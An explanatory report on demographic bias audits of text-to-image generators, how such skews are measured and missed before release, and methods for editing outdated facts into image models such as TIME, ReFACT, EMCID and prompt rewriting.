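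By contrast, BAFIS, a 2026 audit by Klassert and colleagues, found no increase in bias relative to German labour statistics. Most of its 604 German and 453 English prompts came from an existing collection, MAGBIG, and the audit added 302 that ask for groups of people. Five models (DALL·E 3, FLUX.1-dev, Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium) each generated four pictures per prompt, or 21,140 in all. The audit compared these with the German Federal Employment Agency's figures for February 2024. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground leaned less towards men than the German workforce does. BAFIS reports a similar pattern for women in healthcare.

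The choice of models can't fully explain the difference from the US results, since Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1 appear in both studies. The level of detail probably matters more, because BAFIS compares broad sectors, in which opposite errors can cancel out. If a sector has two equally common jobs, one with 20% women and one with 80%, a model that draws no women in the first and only women in the second will match the sector's 50%.

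Klassert and colleagues acknowledge that the match between jobs and sectors is also approximate. German statistics count workers, so common jobs have more influence than rare ones, whereas BAFIS has the same number of prompts for each of its 151 jobs.

The German prompts make the comparison harder still, because some of them specify a woman. One set uses feminine titles such as *Buchhalterin*, a female accountant, and another uses the gender star, a spelling meant to include everyone. In construction and maintenance, women made up 14% of the faces from English prompts and 30% of those from German ones. If the German average included the 151 prompts with feminine titles, and these always produced women, the other German prompts would average only about 6%. The apparently milder skew in German could therefore come from the feminine titles. BAFIS does not show that the models match or soften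 the skew of individual German jobs.

*The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted jobs into five groups by the percentage of Finnish workers in them who are women. The share of women in images from Ideogram, a commercial generator, fell within the range for every group, but some ranges are wide. For jobs that women dominate, any share from 60% to 90% counts as a match. DALL·E 3 drew only 9% women for that group, and 47% for jobs where more than 90% of workers are women.

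This conflicts with two other audits of DALL·E 3. Klassert and colleagues found an equal split between men and women overall, and Hammad and Sowah found mostly women in nearly every job. The audits used different prompts and jobs, and OpenAI's prompt-rewriting software may have added different details or changed between tests. Findings about a commercial product may apply only to the prompts and dates of the audit.

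### What share should a generator aim for?

Which of two models looks less biased can depend on whether they are compared with an even split or with the workforce. In Hammad and Sowah's audit, 78% of the CEOs DALL·E 3 generated were women, while all of SDXL's were men. DALL·E 3 is closer to an even split, at 28 percentage points away compared with SDXL's 50. But women are 31% of US chief executives, and SDXL is closer to that figure, at 31 points away compared with DALL·E 3's 47.

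Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, survey the targets researchers use, one of which is equal shares whatever the real workforce looks like. Seshadri and colleagues also measure bias from a 50:50 split, and note that a model which only preserves the skew in its data may still be undesirable. The argument for equal shares is that a job title doesn't specify a gender, so neither gender should be the default. Visitors to the BAFIS website may have preferred equal shares too. In 459 comparisons between pairs of models, they rated DALL·E 3, which had the most even gender split, best overall on bias. But the site collected no information about who voted, and the bias ratings covered ethnicity as well as gender.

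Equal shares are harder to define for ethnicity, because the target depends on how many groups the researcher uses. Each group would get 25% with the four groups in BAFIS, but about 17% with the six in Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' audit. Equal shares between men and women would also make half the pictured construction workers women, which would mislead anyone who took the pictures as a guide to the present.

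A national workforce target avoids that error, and Bianchi and colleagues, Naik and Nushi, and Gupta and Brown all compare their results with US statistics. But someone has to choose the country, year and job category. For example, women make up 48% of the US category for scientists, while they are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. A workforce target also makes the effects of past barriers to a profession part of the standard for new pictures.

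Researchers have not clearly advocated using the world's workforce as the reference, though it might seem more natural than the US workforce because people in many countries use the same generators. Smith and colleagues mention US labour statistics and census data as baselines, but no worldwide figure. The choice would matter most for ethnicity, because a generator that matched the world's workers would draw far fewer white people than one that matched American workers.

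Zhang and colleagues let the ideal share of each group depend on the context. A picture for a report on Finnish nursing could follow Finnish statistics, while a recruitment poster could show the people an employer hopes to attract. This suits users best when the prompt makes the purpose clear, which "a photo of a nurse" does not. Kuchlous and colleagues propose a minimum share for each group instead of an exact one. A minimum of 20%, for example, would rule out an all-male set of engineers without requiring an even split.

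A more radical position is that workforce statistics are the wrong test. A generated surgeon is an illustration, not a sample from a hospital's staff list, and a single picture cannot reflect a workforce that is 22% female. Anyone who wants equal shares regardless of the workforce already accepts part of this argument. Another version requires equal quality instead of particular shares. Under this standard, which Smith and colleagues call performance parity, a request for a female surgeon should work as well as a request for a male one. A model that fails to draw a female mover when asked for one therefore has a serious fault, whatever the share of women among real movers. But this test does not cover the default images, which are all that most people see if they never specify a gender.

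Whichever target researchers choose, they also need to decide how close a model must come to pass. Smith and colleagues found that many audits measure the distance to a target without setting a passing limit. A limit of 5 percentage points, like the range Naik and Nushi used, requires more pictures than many audits generate. With 100 pictures per job, the measured share would fall outside that range more than a quarter of the time even if the model's true share were exactly 50%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 385 pictures per job.

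## Why do these failures come to light after release?

A stereotype learned in training is present at release and stays until somebody changes the weights or the software around them. A developer can check for it before release, for example by generating 385 pictures of engineers and counting the men. Some facts that later become outdated, however, are still true when the model comes out. The common claim that these faults surface only after deployment is therefore partly right about outdated facts but wrong about stereotypes.

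### Facts that expire before and after release

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator on 25 March 2025. On 6 May, Friedrich Merz succeeded Olaf Scholz as chancellor of Germany. A tester who asked for "the chancellor of Germany" on release day and got a picture of Scholz would have been right to mark it correct. No test before release can catch such an error. A developer can at most list facts that have a known end date, such as a president's term, and test again on that date.

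Other facts expire between the knowledge cutoff and the release. Google DeepMind published its card for Nano Banana 2 in February 2026, 13 months after the model's cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the card for a smaller sister model, gives the same January 2025 cutoff and came out in June 2026, after 17 months. Any knowledge of the German chancellor in either model's weights was out of date before the first customer used it, and one prompt per office would have been enough to check. (A product that searches the web may still draw the right person.)

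Stable Diffusion 1.4's depiction of the US president was also outdated from the start. The model came out in August 2022, 19 months after Joe Biden took office, so anyone could have found the error on release day.

### What the usual quality scores measure

Stereotypes are easy to measure but also easy to miss, partly because the standard scores for image generators measure something else. One of them, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares a large batch of generated images with a large batch of real photographs. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers. The score then measures how far apart the two batches are in the averages of those numbers, $\mu$, and in how the numbers vary together, $\Sigma$:

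$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $g$ stand for real and generated, and a lower score is better. If most of the engineers in the real photographs are men, a generator that also draws mostly men matches them more closely, so copying the skew can improve its FID. The effect of a few engineers on the score would also be hard to see in a batch that includes landscapes, animals and food.

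CLIP score also fails to detect a skew, because it compares each image only with its own prompt. A male engineer and a female engineer both match "a photo of an engineer", so 100 images of men can score as well as an even mix of men and women.

Human ratings have the same weakness when each rater judges only one or two pictures at a time. Google had people rate Imagen 4 for overall preference, visual appeal and how well the image matched the prompt. *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025), the AWS service card for Amazon's diffusion model, uses a broader standard. It counts an image as effective if a skilled evaluator finds that the image shows what the prompt asked for, makes reasonable assumptions about the rest, has no defects and meets the evaluator's standards of safety and fairness. The overall score is the percentage of inputs with an effective result. A male engineer is a reasonable assumption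 for "an engineer", so a model that drew only male engineers could score 100% unless the evaluator looked at many images together.

AWS acknowledges that the model "fills in" what a prompt leaves out and lacks information about how things are distributed in the real world, such as the demographic make-up of the French Foreign Legion in the 1960s. AWS advises customers to define and measure effectiveness for their own uses, so some testing can only happen after release.

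### Four pictures at a time

Users cannot easily notice a skew because they see so few images. DALL·E 2, for example, returned four per prompt. If a generator draws men 75% of the time, the probability that all four pictures show men is $0.75^4$, or about 32%. For a balanced generator, it is $0.5^4$, or about 6%.

| Men among the four pictures | Generator that draws 75% men | Balanced generator |
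|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 6% |
| 3 | 42% | 25% |
| 2 | 21% | 38% |
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 0 | 0.4% | 6% |

The skewed generator is five times as likely as a balanced one to draw four men, so getting four men is some evidence of a skew. But the skewed generator includes at least one woman about two times in three, and its most common result, three men and a woman, is also common from a balanced generator. The two are easier to tell apart with 20 pictures. The skewed generator draws 15 men on average, and a balanced one draws that many or more only 2% of the time. To get 20 pictures, a DALL·E 2 user would have had to run the same prompt five times and keep count, and few people who need one picture of an engineer do that.

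### Prompts that nobody thought to test

Testers also have to choose which prompts to test. Combining 100 jobs, 100 descriptions and 100 settings gives a million prompts, and 100 pictures for each would make 100 million pictures. In December 2025, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues first released a method that automates this choice, described in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2026).

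A language model writes a prompt for a photo of a person, one token at a time, under instructions not to mention gender. At each step, the search considers about 100 ways to continue the text. It tries each one on ten half-finished images, and a small classifier reads the image network's intermediate numbers to predict the perceived gender of the person. The search keeps the ten continuations with the highest score:

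$$J(s) = \log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(a\mid s, \text{noise}_i)\right)$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the text $s$, and including it keeps the prompt natural. The second term rewards prompts that lead to the target gender $a$, averaged over the $K$ half-finished images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After the search, the researchers removed prompts that revealed the gender, generated ten images from each remaining prompt, and labelled the images with a different classifier.

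The table compares the search with two simpler methods. In one, the language model wrote neutral prompts with no guidance. In the other, the researchers told the language model to bias the image subtly towards one gender without naming that gender. The search figures are from its best setting on each model.

| Model | Men: neutral / told to bias / search | Women: neutral / told to bias / search |
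|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 69% / 85% / 91% | 27% / 46% / 66% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 68% / 91% / 90% | 28% / 44% / 64% |
| SDXL | 73% / 90% / 95% | 25% / 50% / 83% |
| FLUX | 55% / 81% / 68% | 42% / 68% / 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 51% / 79% / 71% | 31% / 47% / 36% |

On the three older models, the search was most useful for finding prompts that produce women. The language model could already use stereotypes to write prompts that produce men. On FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, telling the language model to write biased prompts worked better than the search. Plitsis and colleagues may have weakened the search on these two models by using only one half-finished image per prompt to save computing time. Until somebody repeats the test with more half-finished images per prompt, direct instruction looks like the better choice for newer generators, and it takes less computing time.

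An ordinary job list can also hide a gender skew. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a standard set of job prompts produced 53% men, which looks balanced because, according to Plitsis and colleagues, the list contained jobs with opposite stereotypes that cancelled out in the average.

Small additions to a job title considerably changed the gender balance of the images. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. For artists, the share of men was 58% by default, 79% with "focusing intently" and 16% with "ethereally beautiful". Some skews were unrelated to jobs. Words such as "computer" and "saxophone" were associated with men, and "garden" and "cozy" with women. When the prompts described a person in a situation without mentioning a job, the search found some wordings that produced 80% men and others that produced 69% women.

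Some of these discoveries are less surprising because not all the prompts were neutral. The published examples include an engineer in a red dress and a doctor devoted to "her" patient. For SDXL, the researchers discarded 36% of the prompts behind the 83% figure for women because they revealed the person's gender.

The search also found gaps in a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned to show men and women equally often. This version produced 49% men on the standard job prompts but 76% on the prompts the search found. A developer who tested only the standard prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

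A set of 100 search prompts takes two to four hours on one high-end graphics processor, which a company that trains image models can afford. The classifier needs the network's intermediate numbers, so outsiders can run the search only on open models. Only the developers of closed products could run it on those products, and they could do so before release.

### What developers reported at release

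OpenAI knew about the stereotypes in DALL·E 2 before most of the public had access. It published a "Risks and Limitations" document with the limited release in April 2022, before complaints of bias appeared, according to *No quick fix*, an NBC News report reposted by America's Black Holocaust Museum. The prompt "a builder" had produced only men, and "a flight attendant" only women. Some of the early press coverage repeated what OpenAI had already disclosed. For example, a Vox article reproduced in the AI Incident Database illustrated the model's bias with the document's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. Vice's *The AI That Draws What You Type Is Very Racist* reported that OpenAI called its analysis preliminary and offered no solutions.

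OpenAI had also traced part of the skew to its own filters. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, trained with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on a copy without violent and sexual images. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full dataset drew more men than women, and the one trained on the filtered copy drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

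Those two figures lower the ratio of "woman" to "man" by less than 9%, which seems too little to remove nearly every female CEO. The filters may have removed pictures of businesswomen at a much higher rate, or the researchers may have looked at only a few images (they give no counts). OpenAI then gave more weight in training to the kinds of image the filters had thinned out. This brought the change in each word's frequency to about 1% and made the model behave much more like the unfiltered one, which still drew more men than women.

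After the preview had begun, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a further fix, a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that specify neither race nor gender. With this technique, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds, though the company did not give the earlier rate.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), dated the day the new generator came out, has the most detailed figures. OpenAI tested the new generator and DALL·E 3 on prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and on prompts for groups, such as three construction workers, with 20 results for each prompt. The last column shows how many prompts produced more than one gender across their 20 results.

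| Generator and prompts | Men | White | Light skin | Prompts with more than one gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, individuals | 86% | 90% | 90% | 35% |
| GPT-4o, individuals | 79% | 67% | 59% | 46% |
| DALL·E 3, groups | 61% | 81% | 88% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, groups | 56% | 64% | 62% | 100% |

OpenAI presented these results as progress, but acknowledged that the new model still favoured men. The last column understates the skew, because one woman among 20 pictures is enough for a prompt to count as varied. Even so, 54% of GPT-4o's prompts for individuals failed this test. A prompt with a true 75:25 split would fail it only 0.3% of the time.

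OpenAI also measured how evenly each prompt's images were split by gender, on an entropy scale from 0 (all one gender) to 1 (equal shares). GPT-4o averaged 0.27 for individuals, slightly below the score of a 95:5 split. A 79:21 split within every prompt would have scored 0.74, so most of the women must have come from a minority of the prompts. The overall figure of 21% therefore makes the typical prompt look more balanced than it was.

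The 86% for DALL·E 3 adds to the disagreement among outside audits of that product, although OpenAI's prompts were not all about jobs. OpenAI also checked for the opposite error, unwanted variety in images for prompts such as "the founding fathers". This kind of error had led Google to suspend Gemini's generation of pictures of people in 2024. On this check, GPT-4o matched expectations 97% of the time and DALL·E 3 92%.

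OpenAI's system cards for later generators contain no comparable table. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a test with 3,112 prompts written to provoke forbidden images, but no test of who appears in images made from ordinary prompts. The card for Images 2.5 doesn't include such a test either.

Google's cards are similar. Before Imagen 4 came out in May 2025, a team independent of its developers tested it for "representation", but Google published no results. The June 2026 card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image has scores for social media trends and editing with doodles, but none for gender or ethnicity. Google may have tested for these without publishing the results, as it did with Imagen 4, but customers who want to know how often a 2026 product draws surgeons as women have to count for themselves or wait for an outside audit.

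### Why a known fault stays in use

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can replace or withdraw it. Amazon, for example, launched its image model on 3 December 2024 and set its end date at 30 September 2026, according to AWS's *Nova Canvas*. But nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded, such as SDXL, which sits on private computers and inside other companies' products. Releasing a better model doesn't change those copies. Switching a product to a new model also takes work, because the same prompts give different pictures and the product's owner has to test them all again.

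The images also outlast the model that made them. Naik and Nushi warned in 2023 that stereotyped images could return to the web, enter new training data and undo earlier efforts to reduce bias. Google removed AI-generated images from Imagen 4's training data partly for this reason, but a developer can remove only the images it recognises as AI-generated.

Outside auditors can document a fault but seldom find its cause, because they see a product's pictures but not its training data. OpenAI could show that its filters made the CEO problem worse because it had both the filtered and unfiltered versions of the dataset and could train a model on each. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes the training data only as a mixture of public internet material, data from partners, and information from users, trainers and researchers. An auditor who suspects that a filter caused a fault cannot test the idea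 and must rely on the company to investigate.

### One portrait from many pictures

Audits usually report a skew as percentages, which many people will never read. *GLEaN* (Ding, Bent and Wendell, April 2026) presents it as a portrait instead. SDXL generated many images for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". Software discarded faces turned to the side, aligned the rest so that the eyes were in the same place, and took the median colour of each pixel across the images. This produced one blurred face per prompt.

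A face-analysis program classified only six of the 40 portraits as women, including the nurse, the receptionist and the orphan. Portraits for criminal labels and for marginalised groups, such as refugees and homeless people, had darker skin, while those for white-collar jobs had lighter skin. These categories accounted for 59% of the variation in skin tone. The program also rated darker portraits as angrier, but this may partly reflect bias in the program.

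Each portrait is a median, which follows the majority, so a job whose images show 70% men could produce much the same face as one whose images show only men. Six portraits of women out of 40 therefore doesn't mean that 15% of the people SDXL drew were women. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a composite hides the variation among the images behind it. The portraits work best as an introduction to a skew that someone has measured separately by counting.

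To test whether the portraits communicate the problem, the researchers showed 291 people in the US either the portraits or a table of the same results. Both groups recognised the gender and skin-tone biases about equally well, and their trust in AI output fell by similar amounts. People viewed the portraits for 56 seconds on average, compared with 83 seconds for the table. Some participants may have reported what they already believed about AI rather than what they saw. Among Republicans, the portraits also produced more agreement that the patterns were a serious concern, but this result comes from one subgroup and needs testing in a larger study.

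The method needs only finished pictures, so journalists or teachers could apply it to a closed product whose developer publishes no figures. Ding and colleagues warn that the portraits need an accompanying explanation, because a portrait of a dark-skinned "felon" shared without context could strengthen the stereotype it was meant to expose.

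## Can an outdated fact be rewritten in the model's weights?

Retraining a model on newer pictures can update it, but developers have to collect and filter the data again and pay for another training run, even if only one face needs replacing. Model editing is cheaper. It changes a few of the weights to update one association while leaving the rest as they were. Editing also helps users who don't know that a default is wrong, since somebody who missed an election won't think to add the winner's name to a prompt. The developer still has to know the current answer, because editing methods don't find outdated facts by themselves.

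Researchers judge an edit by three measures taken from earlier work on language models. Orgad and colleagues give the example of editing a model so that "a dog" produces green dogs.

- **Efficacy** is how often the edit works on the prompt used to make it, "a dog".
- **Generality** is how often it carries over to related prompts, such as "a puppy" or "a chihuahua".
- **Specificity** is how often it spares unrelated prompts. "A cat" should not produce a green cat.

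Ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on the new association, does badly on these measures. Orgad and colleagues tried it on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with eight test edits. Each took about ten minutes, and the model often produced incoherent images afterwards. The best fine-tuning setting reached 58% generality and 47% specificity. Their method, TIME, reached 68% and 65% on the same eight edits in under a second.

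### TIME: new matrices for cross-attention

TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing) starts from two prompts. The source prompt leaves something open ("a pack of roses"), and the destination prompt specifies it ("a pack of blue roses"). The method then changes the matrices in the cross-attention layers that turn the text's vectors into keys and values:

1. The text encoder converts both prompts into vectors, and TIME pairs each word in the source with the same word in the destination. "Blue" has no partner, so TIME drops it. Its influence remains, because the vector for "roses" in the destination prompt draws on the words before it.
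2. The original matrix $W$ turns each destination vector into a target, $v_i^*$.
3. TIME looks for a new matrix $W'$ that turns the source vectors $c_i$ into nearly the same targets while staying close to $W$.

The third step minimises this loss:

$$\sum_i \lVert W'c_i - v_i^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W'-W\rVert_F^2$$

The first term penalises missing the targets. The second penalises changing the matrix, measured by the sum of the squared changes to its entries, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Both terms are sums of squares, so setting the derivative to zero gives the best matrix directly, without any training:

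$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

TIME edits the key matrix and the value matrix separately in each of the 16 layers. Together these matrices hold 2.2% of the image network's parameters, and the whole edit took about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

### Why an edit leaks

A case small enough to solve by hand shows what can go wrong. Suppose $W$ is the single row $(1, 1)$, so that every vector produces just one number. The source vector is $(1, 0)$, which gives 1, and the edit should raise this to 3. A neighbouring word has the vector $(0.8, 0.6)$, which gives 1.4. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula yields

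$$W' = (3.1,\ 0.1)\begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = (2.818,\ 1)$$

The table also includes a word whose vector, $(0, 1)$, has no overlap with the source.

| Word | Before the edit | After, with $\lambda=0.1$ | After, with $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source (target 3) | 1 | 2.82 | 2 |
| Neighbour | 1.4 | 2.85 | 2.2 |
| Word with no overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the smaller $\lambda$, the source almost reaches its target. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 moves the neighbour less, but the source then gets only halfway to its target. In both cases the neighbour moves 80% as far as the source, because its overlap with the source vector is 0.8. In this example, raising $\lambda$ therefore weakens the edit without making it more selective.

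Whether the leak is a fault depends on what the neighbouring word means. If the source is "dog", movement in "puppy" counts as generality, while the same movement in "cat" counts as a failure of specificity. The formula accounts only for the overlap between vectors, not for which neighbours should change.

The real model behaved similarly when Orgad and colleagues varied $\lambda$ on their eight test edits. Raising it from 0.1 to 100,000 cut generality from 68% to 33% but improved specificity only from 65% to 75%. These $\lambda$ values are probably so much larger than in the toy case because the model's text vectors are much longer.

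For their main test, Orgad and colleagues wrote TIMED, a set of 147 edits. Each comes with five related prompts whose images should change and five nearby ones whose images should not. They removed 43 of the edits because Stable Diffusion 1.4 often failed to draw the desired result even when the prompt asked for it explicitly. For the other 104, they used CLIP to measure whether each image was closer to the source text or the destination text.

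| Measure | Unedited model | After TIME | Best result to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 10.5% | 88.1% | 98.1% |
| Generality | 12.3% | 69.0% | 94.7% |
| Specificity | 90.1% | 68.3% | 90.1% |

The last column comes from the unedited model, with explicit requests for the first two measures. TIME usually made the change on the prompt it edited, but specificity fell by 22 points. The general quality scores did not reflect this damage, and FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10.

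TIME can only redirect a prompt to something the model already draws well. Across the edits, its success was strongly correlated (0.73) with the unedited model's success on explicit requests. It therefore can't make the model draw an official who was unknown before the knowledge cutoff. The method also scaled poorly. When Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits at once, efficacy stayed at 89%, but specificity dropped to 47%.

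Most edits in TIMED are more like making roses blue than updating who holds political office. Replacing "the President of the United States" with "Joe Biden" does not fit TIME's original format because the two phrases have no words to pair.

### ReFACT: one key and one value

Arad and colleagues designed ReFACT to replace outdated facts. It changes a single layer of the text encoder, about 0.24% of the model's parameters, and leaves the image network unchanged. The idea comes from research on language models, in which a layer's weight matrix works like a lookup table. The matrix takes in a vector that represents the subject (the key) and outputs a vector that represents what the model associates with that subject (the value).

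To change the president, ReFACT first runs the prompt and records the key at the last word of the office's name. It then obtains a vector for the target, either from the text "Joe Biden" or from a photograph of him, which CLIP's image encoder can convert into a comparable vector. Next it searches for a new value, $v^*$, that would bring the vector for the whole prompt close to the target's. Finally, it changes the weights so that the old key produces the new value:

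$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Here $k$ is the key and the matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying both sides by $k$ cancels everything except $v^*$, so the edited key gives exactly the new value. This is a rank-one edit, so it adds the same vector to every output, scaled by how strongly the input resembles the key. $C$ reduces this scaling in directions that ordinary text uses heavily, which protects unrelated phrases more than TIME's single $\lambda$ does.

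Arad and colleagues tested the method on TIMED and on a new dataset, RoAD, which covers roles and the appearance of people and objects. One RoAD edit makes the model depict Canada's prime minister as Beyoncé. Afterward, the prompt "Canada's PM giving a speech" produced an image of Beyoncé in front of a Canadian flag, so the edit carried over to an abbreviation and a new scene.

In a comparison by Xiong and colleagues, ReFACT reached 93% efficacy, 86% generality and 96% specificity on RoAD, and a lower 82% generality and 79% specificity on TIMED. These scores don't show that the problem is nearly solved, because they depend on the same lenient test that Orgad and colleagues used, in which an image passes if CLIP scores it as closer to the new description than to the old one.

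### EMCID: hundreds of edits at once

A real model has many outdated facts, and side effects build up when edits are applied one after another. Xiong and colleagues designed EMCID (Editing Massive Concepts in Diffusion Models) to apply the edits together.

The method has two stages. In the first, it finds a new value for each concept separately. The search adjusts the value until the text vector for "the US president" resembles the one for "Joe Biden" and the image network also predicts similar noise for both. This takes up to 92 seconds per concept on one graphics card. In the second stage, EMCID inserts all the new values into the text encoder, spreading the changes over every layer except the last. For each layer, it calculates

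$$W^* = W + \alpha\,(V - WK)K^\top\left[(1-\alpha)\,C + \alpha KK^\top\right]^{-1}$$

The columns of $K$ are the keys of all the concepts to edit, and the columns of $V$ are their new values. As in ReFACT, $C$ represents the keys to protect, which Xiong and colleagues estimated from a large set of captions. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between editing and protection. Inserting 300 edits takes less than ten seconds, but finding the new values one after another could take more than seven hours.

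In the toy case, the result depends heavily on what $C$ includes. Suppose the neighbour, $(0.8, 0.6)$, is the only vector to protect, and $\alpha$ is one half. The formula gives $W^* = (3, -1.67)$, which brings the source to its target of 3 and keeps the neighbour at exactly 1.4. But protecting only the neighbour moves the word with no overlap, which TIME left unchanged, from 1 to −1.67. Estimating $C$ from many captions extends protection to ordinary language, but rare names and unusual phrases may still get little of it.

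EMCID is best known for editing up to 1,000 concepts, a figure that comes from removing artists' styles by making the model treat every artist's name as "art". Xiong and colleagues call this task less challenging than replacing one thing with another, which they tested on up to 300 concepts. Their comparison method, UCE, ruined the model's general image quality by the time it had removed 500 styles, while EMCID barely changed it even after removing 1,000.

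Correcting mistaken names was harder. Xiong and colleagues edited the 140 names that the model misunderstood, such as "snowbird", all at once. They measured success by an image classifier's confidence that the picture showed the right thing. This confidence rose by an average of 57 percentage points on simple prompts and 35 on more varied ones. For things they had not edited, it fell by 14 points, a substantial drop for correcting 140 names.

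The image network may contribute little to the first stage. With 100 edits, matching only the text vectors raised the classifier's confidence in the new concept by 51 points, compared with 53 when EMCID also matched the noise predictions.

EMCID can also take photographs instead of a destination prompt, so it might work for people the model does not know by name. Xiong and colleagues used photographs to correct six kinds of object, but they did not show that the method can teach the model a new politician's face. A developer might have to first teach the model the face from a few photographs, a technique called personalisation, and then connect the office to that person.

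### When a near miss counts as success

A picture can be closer to "Beyoncé" than to "Canada's prime minister" without looking much like Beyoncé. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, therefore proposed a stricter test. Before editing anything, they had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw the target person by name with 50 seeds, and measured how well CLIP matched each picture to the name. They then required an edited image to score at least

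$$\hat\mu - 2\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average score of those 50 pictures and $\hat\sigma$ is their standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 98% of genuine pictures of the target pass. The stricter test agreed better than the old one with labels from a vision-language model, and human labels showed the same pattern.

The table compares the results on RoAD.

| Method | Test | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
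|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFACT | Closer to the new text than the old | 93% | 86% | 96% |
| ReFACT | Stricter threshold | 39% | 54% | 89% |
| EMCID | Closer to the new text than the old | 94% | 90% | 91% |
| EMCID | Stricter threshold | 85% | 69% | 84% |

Gu and colleagues reran the methods themselves, so differences in set-up may explain part of the drop. But their example pictures suggest that many earlier successes were near misses. ReFACT often moved a face towards the target person without producing a recognisable likeness, which makes the picture useless for showing an office-holder. Rewording the prompt could also change the face. When Gu and colleagues edited "the president of the United States" and then asked for "the American president", the portrait looked distorted and differed from the one produced by the original wording.

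They also built a harder set of edits, CAKE (Counterfactual Assessment of Text-to-image Knowledge Editing), with 100 false facts, such as Tim Cook being president of the United States, and 1,500 prompts to test them. Besides the usual three measures, CAKE tests paraphrases ("the leader of the United States") and scenes that require two edited facts. All of these figures use the stricter threshold.

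| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Paraphrases | Two facts together | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 97% |
| TIME, adapted to roles | 4% | 13% | 10% | 5% | 86% |
| ReFACT | 34% | 42% | 34% | 36% | 31% |
| EMCID | 83% | 48% | 39% | 41% | 20% |
| MPE | 94% | 89% | 63% | 73% | 71% |

The first four rows show how far the weight edits fall short. EMCID's edits usually worked for the exact phrase edited but for only 39% of the paraphrases. TIME has the best specificity of the three weight-editing methods mainly because it changed little.

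EMCID's specificity is only 20% on CAKE, compared with 84% on RoAD, probably because of the choice of prompts. CAKE checks things closely linked to the role, such as "flag of the United States" for "president of the United States". Both phrases end in "States", where EMCID takes its key, so an edit there can easily affect everything else that belongs to the country. A developer who checked only other countries' leaders would miss this.

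### Rewriting the prompt instead

The last row of the table is for a method that doesn't change the image model, which Gu and colleagues call MPE (Memory-based Prompt Editing). It keeps the updated facts in a list outside the model. When a prompt arrives, a search program finds the most relevant fact on the list. A language model, GPT-3.5 in these experiments, then decides whether the prompt mentions the role in that fact in any form. If it does, the language model replaces the role with the person's name, so "the U.S. president reading a book" becomes "Joe Biden reading a book". The process repeats until no relevant fact remains, and then the image model receives the prompt.

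MPE had the best overall score on CAKE, RoAD and TIMED. With all 100 CAKE edits active, it also kept the most of its overall score, 96%, compared with 62% for EMCID and 57% for ReFACT. TIME's score fell to zero, and its images were often pure noise.

Most of MPE's errors came from the rewriting. Even with a single fact on the list, when the search can't pick the wrong one, MPE failed on 37% of the paraphrases, so GPT-3.5 probably missed the role or rewrote the prompt badly. GPT-3.5 could also replace too much, such as by turning "flag of the United States" into "Tim Cook". A language model from 2026 would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but nobody has published that comparison on CAKE.

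The comparison favours MPE in one respect, because Gu and colleagues chose only target people whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 could already draw by name. Replacing the role with the name was therefore almost guaranteed to work. Both MPE and TIME would fail for a newly elected official who did not appear in the model's training data.

MPE also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who downloads them without the list gets the old default. Gu and colleagues point out that the list creates a security risk too, because an attacker who adds an entry can change the pictures every user receives. Still, for a company that already rewrites prompts before they reach its image model, keeping a list of current office-holders is much simpler than editing weights.

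### Edits that go out of date

Arad and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues all use the example of updating the US president to Joe Biden. Stable Diffusion 1.4's original default became correct again in January 2025, so the simplest way to update a copy with that edit is now to remove the edit.

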